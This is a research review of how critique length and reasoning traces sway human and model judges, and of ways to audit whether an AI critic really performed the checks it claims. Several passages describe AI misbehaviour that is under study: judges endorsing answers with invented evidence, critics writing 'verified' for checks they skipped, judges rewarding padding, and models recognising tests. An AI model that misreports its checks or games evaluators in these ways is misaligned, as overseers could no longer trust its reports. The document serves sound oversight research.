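A critique can also be too short, since readers can't act on a flaw that the critic never mentions and they didn't notice. Saunders and colleagues showed people up to eight model-written objections to a summary, in addition to whatever they found themselves. The extra flaws that people reported could have been an illusion, if they had simply accepted bad objections. So the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose:

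- Readers with the model's objections found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them.
- The writers considered 71% of the assisted readers' objections valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers' objections.
- The number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the time that readers took hardly changed.

This is the best evidence that a longer list of objections can help people catch errors. In a separate comparison, the model's objections were helpful less often than human ones. Readers were probably filtering out some of the bad objections, since the share of valid ones would probably have fallen if they had accepted everything. Most of the extra objections were about minor flaws, but there were also more about serious ones.

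With CriticGPT, its code critic, OpenAI could choose how many objections to show. McAleese and colleagues did this with a search that works as follows:

1. The software makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code, which forces it to comment on something.
2. The critic writes four possible continuations, and a model trained on human ratings of critiques scores them.
3. The software keeps the best two and makes the critic quote another passage in each.
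4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques to choose from, and the software picks one by the rule mentioned earlier, score + c × number of quoted passages, where c is a constant.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If each comment adds a bonus, c, of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If c is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one ranks higher. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of c, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. They say they don't know which balance between missed bugs and false objections would help human reviewers most.

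People can remove some of the false objections. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and less often added them. Their final critiques covered about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT's, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. They still contained more of these than critiques people wrote without help, so the reviewers had evidently left some false objections in.

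In the same study, researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second reviewers who had no critique marked down only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Without planted errors to check against, this comparison can't show whether the critiques revealed real flaws or persuaded people to give lower ratings. The 24% also covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average.

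Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and later trials of code review have been less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with or without a ChatGPT review to start from. Those who had one mostly looked at the places it pointed to, and they found no more high-severity problems than developers working alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, adds that developers given a review found more low-severity problems but saved no time overall and were no more confident. Working out what each comment meant and checking it against the code took up any time the review had saved.

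A long list of objections can therefore divert the reader's attention as well as take up time. If the developers mostly check what the critique mentions, they may miss a serious bug that the critic missed. Weak evidence from peer review suggests a similar effect. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of one paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made the ratings more similar, though with one paper and four people this could easily be chance.

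How much attention a longer critique deserves depends on how many of its objections are useful. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with those of human reviewers. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that the humans had raised, along with many others, of which about 40% were meaningful. A developer who checks all the extra issues will find some useful ones, but more than half won't matter. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI chose fewer false alarms over catching more bugs in its deployed code reviewer, to keep developers' trust. Inside the company, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Having a second critic check objections before anyone reads them, as in DeepSeek's meta-verification, is another way to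 reduce the time readers waste on bad ones.

### Doing well by deferring

People can do better with an AI's help without evaluating anything it tells them. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Researchers took this as encouraging for scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that some of the gain may have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise going with the model's.

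Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, the person scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5%. If the model is right on 70% of every kind of question, and the person uses its answers instead of guessing, the two together score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, which is higher than either scores alone. But the person has corrected the model only on questions they could already answer. When models can answer nearly everything better than their overseers can, this strategy becomes deference to the model.

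In the transcripts for factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. This is the opposite of what one would expect if cross-examining the model were the key to success. However, hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, a problem that also affects comparisons of long and short reasoning traces. Recchia and colleagues have better support from a second set of questions, about stories too long for people to finish in the time they had. People couldn't already know the answers to these questions, and the pattern disappeared.

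This reanalysis concerns chat, not critiques, so it doesn't undermine Saunders and colleagues' result on hidden flaws. It does weaken the evidence from studies that show only that people score higher with AI explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), for example, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, and a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The volunteers could have made the same gains by going along with explanations that were usually right. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found little benefit from combining human and AI judgments on 1,886 problems, with a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from its basic method.

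Recchia and colleagues also ran a new trial, with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and argument, with a warning that it was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This kind of extra length sounds especially useful because it tells the reader how to check the answer.

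The guidance didn't help. The group with it got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%, while accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. This was partly because the guidance was mediocre. On the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took that as support. A long critique gives readers many statements to look up, most of them true even when the verdict is wrong, and each one they confirm may raise their confidence in the rest. Recchia and colleagues stress that their result covers simple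 methods and non-expert readers, and that stronger methods may do better.

### Arguments for and against

Readers might catch more errors if the extra text argued against the verdict as well as for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The readers had finished high school but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, in one of five formats, with 25 readers per format. The last column of the table shows discrimination, as defined above.

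| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning trace made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided format did. The full trace also did at least as well as its much shorter summary. These results don't support the abstract's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided format helps them tell the difference. The two-sided format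 is still the better choice for an overseer if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, because readers accepted the fewest wrong answers with it.

Even that advantage is uncertain, because each percentage is based on about 100 judgments. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to seven judgments. *Confirmation Bias* also reports an earlier experiment in which some people saw arguments for both possible answers while chatting with GPT-3.5. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for people who only chatted, but the model alone scored 75%.

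A third experiment, in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), found a much larger benefit. People had to choose the legal provision that applied to a piece of illegal online content. Some had "evaluative" assistance, which usually means laying out evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, their odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times those of people with conventional explanations, with a 95% interval from 4 to 28. For example, if 30% of people had chosen correctly with conventional explanations, an elevenfold increase in the odds would raise this to about 82%. The benefit may have been larger than in the other two experiments because people can compare a legal provision with the content in front of them more easily than they can check a physics problem.

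Palod and colleagues also asked readers whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers said yes to 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the full reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they played no part in producing the answers. R1 wrote the traces before it answered, though they may be unfaithful too. Developers who choose between critics by asking readers which critiques best explain the verdict could easily end up with critiques written to fit it.

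## How model judges respond to longer critiques

Another model often reads a critique before any person does. DeepSeek's meta-verifier and the Qwen team's MetaJudge both graded critiques, and their grades fed into the critic's reward. If such a grader gives longer critiques higher scores, training will make longer critiques more likely even when they are no better.

Singhal and colleagues, cited in *Penalizing Length* (2025), found that rewarding answers for length alone could reproduce much of the improvement that models got from reward models trained on human preferences. Most of the evidence on model judges also comes from answers or reasoning traces, so it shows only indirectly how these judges would treat a long critique.

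### Measuring length bias

A judge usually compares two answers. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define its length bias as

accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better.

A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100 points, and a judge that is equally accurate in both cases scores 0. GPT-4o scored 32.9 points when it compared answers to questions about pictures. To see what this means, call the two accuracies p and q, and suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. The judge picks the longer answer in a share p of that half and 1 − q of the other half, so overall it picks the longer answer in a share

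(p + 1 − q) / 2 = (1 + length bias) / 2

of the pairs. For GPT-4o, that would be about 66%.

Longer answers are often better, so counting how often a judge picks them isn't enough to show bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, people comparing Hindi answers for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. The formula accounts for this but treats the human labels as correct. If people also reward padding, as the evaluators of conference reviews did, the formula will miss any bias the judge shares with them.

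The judge may also be responding to the detail that comes with length. Zou and colleagues made the same comparison for informativeness, meaning how much explanation, fact and context an answer adds to a minimal reply. GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when the more informative answer was better and only 26.3% when it was worse, a gap of 59 points. Among pairs of similar length, the gap was still 44.6 points. Much of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for detail, whether or not the detail is true. A critic could exploit this by inventing specific objections, even in a fairly short critique.

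Reducing a judge's length bias doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer for comparison, its length bias fell to 16.9 points, but its accuracy also fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%. Mukherjee and Sitaram got a similar result when they removed the length direction from judges' activations. Zou and colleagues did better by having the judge correct both answers against the picture and merge them before choosing. Accuracy rose to 75.8%, although the length bias was 20.3 points, higher than with the simpler method.

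### Models compared with people

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had people and models choose between spoken answers. People picked the longer answer 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one. The gap was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that model judges overvalue length more than people do, but Gemini's gap is well below the human one, and Qwen's isn't clearly above it. Qwen picked the longer answer 58.6% of the time and people 56.5%, with overlapping error margins. The software also paired answers according to their current ratings, so people and models probably didn't judge the same pairs.

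*PRIMEAPE*, from November 2026, gives a better comparison because it measures model judges against people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less. On average, judges favoured them by 4.7 points more than people did. Cases where the human annotators saw no difference are especially informative, because the judge has little reason to prefer either answer on quality. When a judge picked a winner in these cases, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

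Length matters much more on some tasks than on others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when the same judge ranked answers to the same medical question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. But *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.15 between length and score, and GPT-5 gained nothing from answers two to four times as long as those of the specialised models. A longer medical answer may also be a better one, so these correlations can't establish how much of the effect is bias.

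Length can also bias a critic's own verdict. *MMReview* (2025) found that models reviewing research papers gave higher scores to longer manuscripts, while human reviewers' scores often didn't follow that trend.

### Padding and truncation

Researchers can separate a judge's bias toward length from a fair preference for completeness by varying the length of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with elaboration but no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A good judge should call the padded pairs ties, or slightly prefer the original, but should prefer the complete answer to the truncated one.

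The table shows how much more often each judge picked the padded answer than the original, on a scale from −1 (never) to 1 (always). The last column gives the same measure for answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, compared with plain prose with the same content.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
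| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs. GPT-4o and Claude didn't favour padding, so they probably chose the complete answers for their content. Llama and the two Gemini models could have chosen them for either content or length. Claude chose the unpadded answer more often than the padded one, but the difference was six pairs out of 50, which could be chance.

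Every judge except Llama showed a stronger preference for markdown than for padding. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. A long critique usually has headings and lists as well as extra words, so a judge might favour it for its layout. Soumik tried several ways of prompting the judges and combining their verdicts, but none consistently reduced the preference for padding.

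The pairs can't support Soumik's conclusion that Llama and the Gemini models favour length regardless of quality, because the longer answer was never the worse one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs where it was worse in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They had a model lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one, then kept 291 pairs where a stronger model still agreed with the original human preference. After the rewriting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 11.2% of its previously correct verdicts wrong, compared with 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% for o4-mini and 66.0% for GPT-3.5.

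Some of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the benchmark, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much harder to explain by chance. The reasoning models did better than GPT-3.5, but length still led them to change a fair number of correct verdicts. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes a harder test, in which the judge must choose between a bare correct answer and a long, wrong chain of reasoning.

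### Fluent reasoning for a wrong answer

A critique argues for a verdict, so judges' response to argument matters as much as their response to length. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. Judges then decided whether each answer was correct, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing the reasoning trace.

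Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns" was. It answered Amanda Kessel, but the right answer is Lisa Stelly. In its trace, the model placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent story about a fan who knew the band. Weak judges tended to accept reasoning like this.

The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers that each judge accepted, with and without the trace, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the difference between these shares, the same measure of discrimination used earlier for human readers. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

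| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 35 → 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 36 → 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 58 → 54 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 46 → 52 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 62 → 48 points |

The trace led the weaker judges to accept almost any answer. Tu and colleagues say that strong judges are more selective and can use the trace as evidence. Claude's overall accuracy did rise from 75.8% to 84.0%, but this was because it became stricter on a set where most answers were wrong. After reading the trace, it rejected nearly half of the right answers and, by this measure, became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on this measure, and its gain of 5 points could be chance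 because the set has just 116 right answers.

On easy questions, where most answers are right, a judge can have high overall accuracy while accepting most of the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the mathematics word problems in GSM8K correctly. When it judged those answers with the trace, its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted 99% of all answers, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to about 87%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading the trace. Tu and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look more plausible.

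They also edited the traces to find out what the judges were responding to. To disrupt fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. To test factuality, they then made some or all of these sentences false. The answers didn't change, and 44.8% of them were right. The table shows the percentage that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Answer only | With trace | True sentences at start | True sentences at end | False sentences at start |
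|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Adding four irrelevant sentences to the start of the trace cancelled its whole persuasive effect on Qwen3-8B, and making those sentences false lowered acceptance by another 13 points. False sentences affected GPT-4o less consistently, and it accepted more answers when all four were false than when all four were true. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost no answers after any of these edits, even though nearly half were right. It seems to have rejected answers because their traces were damaged, which is no better a check than accepting answers because their traces read smoothly.

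The edits made the traces longer but usually lowered acceptance, so judges don't reward just any extra words. They might not penalise padding in a critique, though, because padding normally stays on topic. Tu and colleagues also made the judges give a verdict without reasoning first, and judges that do reason first may be harder to mislead.

### How judges come to endorse a wrong answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks at what judges write when they get a verdict wrong. A stronger model answered each problem, another copy of it agreed or disagreed as a critic, and a weaker model judged the answer. The problems were programming tasks or puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Claude Opus then labelled the reasoning behind the verdicts with the four modes introduced earlier, and could give the same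 piece of reasoning more than one label.

| Mode | In brief | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own checking | 78–100% of right verdicts by the three stronger judges |
| Shortcut | Repeats claims unchecked | 92–100% of wrong endorsements of code by two weaker judges |
| Frame inheritance | Checks within the author's framing | 89–100% of judges' wrong endorsements on the puzzles, 85–100% of critics' on both tasks |
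| Rationalisation | Argues for the wrong verdict | 67–100% of judges' wrong rejections |

Critics that wrongly endorsed an answer had nearly always accepted the author's framing. One judge did the same with a puzzle where the author claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge compared the output's rows with the rows this rule would produce, found that they matched and endorsed the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. It had checked whether the author followed the rule, but not whether the rule was right. One of the puzzle's worked examples would have disproved the rule. A longer review of this kind could check more rows and still miss the mistake.

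Other written checks were false. In one programming task, the critic correctly warned that the code failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, responded with a table of test cases in which the code had a special rule for n = 0 and printed the right answer. The code contained no such rule, but the judge endorsed the code with a stated confidence of 0.99.

A critique can also make a judge check less. When gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Claude Opus labelled whether the judge had checked, and no person reviewed those labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors probably don't explain a drop this large. The three stronger judges kept checking, and the critic reduced their wrong endorsements by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the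 author's defence.

Requiring judges to write out more checks had mixed results. Under the original instructions, judges had to be sceptical and trace an example themselves. In one case, the judge invented an indexing bug that the previous line of code already prevented. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1, a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, from 0.66 to 0.75 when the model saw only the answer. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score from 0.79 to 0.72.

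### Changing the length of the critique

The debate study comes close to varying a critique's length, because some judges saw only the critic's opening statement while others also saw later rebuttals. For the three stronger judges, the extra text changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts and didn't measurably affect their scores. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, switched from rejecting to endorsing the answer in 104 cases and the other way in 28, but its error rate barely changed. The rebuttals included the author's replies as well as more text from the critic, so the author's arguments may have caused the shift toward endorsing.

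*MM-CRITIC* (2025) measured how a model judge scores critiques of answers to questions about images. Models that wrote longer critiques tended to get higher scores, and no model scored above 8 if its critiques averaged less than 1,000 in length. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for comprehensive, step-by-step reasoning. But they compared different models, and a model that writes longer critiques may also find more real flaws.

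Length could also make a bad critique harder to detect, because a judge might overlook a false objection in the middle of a long text. *Penalizing Length* cites evidence that model evaluators mark fewer errors in translations when the input is longer. But *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the texts in six datasets by length and found no general decline in judges' accuracy as the texts got longer. On a creative writing dataset, some judges were more accurate on the longer texts.

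The conference trial that padded human reviews would be a better template for an experiment. Researchers could have a judge grade a critique of the n³ − n proof, then grade a version that adds only a restatement of the theorem and a claim that the proof was checked carefully. If the grade goes up, the judge is rewarding padding. A third version, without the explanation that 12 is a counterexample, would test whether the grade depends on the support for the objection.

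## How to test whether a stated check was performed

The most obvious way to test a stated check is to repeat it. If a critic writes "step 4 verified" and step 4 turns out to be false, the critic either skipped the check or did it badly. But if step 4 is true, repeating the check doesn't show whether the critic did it. To learn more, an auditor can put an error into the step and see whether the verdict changes, make the critic quote its evidence before it gives a verdict, or compare its claims with a log of the tools it ran.

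### Repeating the check

Repeating a check takes little effort when a program can do it, but the program needs testing too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four program set-ups that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so every rejection was the program's mistake. The four accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. One of them also accepted 10,001 where the right answer was 10,000, because it tolerated any error of up to one part in ten thousand. The same program gave no verdict on about 13% of the rewritten answers, which Xin counts separately from rejections. Anyone who repeats a critic's checks by program should do the same, because a program's failure to read a step isn't evidence that the step is wrong.

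*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) had critics fill in a structured record, because ordinary prose is hard for a program to check. The critics looked for memory bugs in C code, such as a "use after free", where code releases a piece of memory and then uses it. In one example, a critic correctly reported such a bug but blamed a harmless function because of a misleading comment. A judge model that read the critic's prose accepted the explanation. The structured record requires the critic to list each pointer it tracked, each operation that changed the pointer's state (for example from "allocated" to "freed") and the path through the code where this happened. An auditing system, which is mostly an ordinary program, then checks whether those operations appear in the code and whether the verdict follows from them.

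Hu and colleagues tested the system by planting faults in the records. For use-after-free bugs, it caught every record that put the state changes in the wrong order, while GPT-4.1, auditing the records alone, caught none. But the system caught only 53% of faults such as an invented variable or a missing operation, compared with 98% for a Mistral model, which raised almost no false alarms. So a program and a model may work best together. Even a record that passes every check shows only that the critique fits the code, since the critic could have reached its verdict before filling in the record.

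Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, compared checkable evidence with prose directly. They trained critics to decide whether a picture matched its prompt and, when it didn't, to identify the error. Some critics explained the error in words, and a second model judged whether the explanation meant the same as a reference explanation. Others drew a box around the error, and a program compared it with a reference box:

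overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

Two boxes of 100 square centimetres that share 50 would score 50 / 150, or about 0.33.

Training with boxes and training with explanations produced almost equally accurate critics. On a test of visual checking, one model scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and another scored 0.671 and 0.670. Scoring a box took 0.021 milliseconds, while scoring an explanation took 20.2. The paper's claim that boxes "beat" text is therefore true of scoring time but not of accuracy.

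Extra text can't raise a box's score, so a critic gains nothing from padding. But someone has to supply the reference boxes, and a box shows where an error is, not what is wrong. A critic that approves a picture draws no box, so this format, like meta-verification of proofs, provides no evidence about the checks behind an approval.

### Planting an error

Planting an error that the check should catch is a direct test of whether a critic performed it. This works even when the original work is sound, where a check that was performed and one that was only claimed would otherwise look alike.

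The auditor also needs clean copies of the work, because some critics change their verdicts even when the input is identical. *Veritas* (2026), which includes an audit of the graders behind several benchmarks, reports that one model judge did this in 72 of 500 tasks. If an auditor ran such a judge once before planting an error and once after, a random change in verdict could easily look like a successful check.

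*EngTrace* (2025) reports an audit of this kind, using 120 sound solutions to engineering problems. In 60, the researchers changed one digit in an intermediate result. In the other 60, they misstated a rule or formula without changing any digits. Each judge saw the faulty and original steps separately. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the faulty version but not the original. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. An auditor who planted only wrong digits would have missed this weakness.

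The following audit is invented. A critic reviews short proofs like the one about n³ − n, and whenever it accepts a proof it writes "step 2 verified" and "step 4 verified". The auditor tests each claim as follows:

1. Give the critic 50 valid proofs and count how many it rejects.
2. Make 50 copies with one error in the step the critic says it checked, and count the rejections again.
3. Subtract the share of clean proofs rejected from the share of faulty copies rejected.
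4. If the difference is small, show the critic the faulty step with only the steps before it, and ask whether it follows.

| Claimed check | Clean proofs rejected | Faulty copies rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 82 points |
| Step 4 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 points |

The critic usually performs its check of step 2 but hardly ever performs its check of step 4, even though it wrote "step 4 verified" about the 44 faulty copies it accepted. With samples of this size, the 95% intervals are roughly 71 to 93 points for step 2 and −10 to 14 points for step 4. These intervals are narrow enough to distinguish a check the critic usually performs from one it usually skips, but not one it performs 40% of the time from one it performs 55% of the time.

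The same counts show how much a reader should trust the critic when it says it verified a step. Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that a step contains an error like the planted ones. The critic accepted 47 clean proofs and 6 with a faulty step 2, so after it writes "step 2 verified", the chance of an error falls to 6 / 53, or about 11%. For step 4 it accepted 45 clean proofs and 44 faulty ones, so "step 4 verified" is almost uninformative, lowering the chance of an error only to 44 / 89, or 49%.

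In the last part of the audit, the auditor asks the critic about step 4 alone to find out why it didn't do the check during the full review. If the critic now catches 40 of the 50 faulty versions, it could have done the check, and having it review one step at a time might solve the problem. If it catches only 6, it couldn't do the check, at least when asked this way, and the auditor needs a better critic or a program. This test also needs clean controls, in case the critic objects to any step it is asked about.

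An auditor who wants to know how the critic handles one particular proof, rather than how it behaves in general, can fix any flaws in that proof, then run the critic 50 times on the fixed version and 50 times on a copy of it with an error added.

### What planted errors can miss

A critic that catches planted errors may still miss natural ones, which are often subtler. One remedy is to plant omissions, since natural errors are often omissions. In *Veritas*, researchers removed one block of changes from the correct solution to each of 106 programming tasks, and 36 of the incomplete solutions still got full marks from the official checks.

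Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took more care than most to make their planted errors realistic. They altered software so that it no longer did what its documentation described. For example, they changed a program that should accept only exact matches so that it accepted answers with a similar meaning. The software's existing tests had to pass before and after each change, while a new test of the documented behaviour had to pass before and fail after. This shows that the error is real and that a critic can't find it just by running the existing tests.

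The critic may also detect a planted error without checking the step that contains it. If the error changes the conclusion of step 2, the critic can notice that step 5 no longer fits. The copy P₂ avoids this problem, because "n is odd, so n is a multiple of 3" leads to the same conclusion as the original step. But when the conclusion is still true, a lenient critic might notice the error and accept the proof anyway as essentially sound. The audit would then wrongly count the step as unchecked. It therefore helps to count how many critiques name the planted error, as well as counting the verdicts.

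Critics may also recognise that they are being tested and check more carefully than usual. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, during a set of cybersecurity challenges, GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of samples and the other models in fewer than 10%. These models were carrying out tasks rather than reviewing work, and they may have had suspicions that they didn't write down. Still, a crude error in an otherwise polished proof could easily look like a test. Mixing a few natural-looking errors into ordinary submissions should make the audit harder to recognise, though collecting enough cases would take longer.

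### Evidence before the verdict

Written evidence can affect a verdict only if it comes first. Tapwal and colleagues tested a format that enforces this order, which they call Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries. It has to quote or cite the exact passages that support each note, and it can't give a verdict yet.
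2. The software locks the notes. The judge then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the judge adds one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

They compared this format with a direct one, in which the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation, and with one that tells the judge to consider the same four criteria but locks nothing. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw them under five conditions:

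- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- Truth: one label attributes a summary to a language model and the other to traditional software. (For the paraphrases, this "truth" is only nominal.)
- Flip: the labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry badges that sound credible but mean nothing.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the original labels and can revise its verdict.

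The table gives the range across the five judges. For the last two rows, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

| Measure | Direct verdict | Four criteria | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal summaries called a tie, without labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts revised after the labels changed | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
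| Explanations that fit the padding, such as praise for detail | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Locking the evidence gave the best result in every row, but the high tie rate in the first row may explain much of the improvement in the others. A judge that calls most pairs a tie has few preferences that a label or padding could reverse. A tie is the right verdict for these pairs, so the improvement is real. But a judge that called every pair a tie would do even better, so these results can't show whether the locked format still detects a worse summary. Adding a serious error to one of the two summaries would test that.

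The padding results are the most relevant to long critiques. The judge was more susceptible to padding when told to consider four criteria than when given the direct format, so a more structured critique isn't necessarily more careful. But in the printed prompt, the four-criteria judge also gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't have guided the verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues' main measure of the labels' influence is harder to interpret. It is the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes towards the verdict the labels favour, so if only one verdict in 1,000 changed, and it changed in that direction, the score would be 1.00. With the Truth labels, the direct format scored 1.00 for all five judges and the locked format scored between 0.00 and 0.77. With the Flip labels, the direct format scored about 0. The two summaries were equally good, so if the labels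 had been driving the verdicts, swapping them should have moved the verdicts just as strongly the other way. The judges may instead have favoured the same summary whenever any labels appeared.

With the placebo badges, the direct format scored about 1.00 for three of the judges, and the locked format still reached 0.50 to 0.63 for some judges. Locking therefore doesn't completely remove the influence of irrelevant labels.

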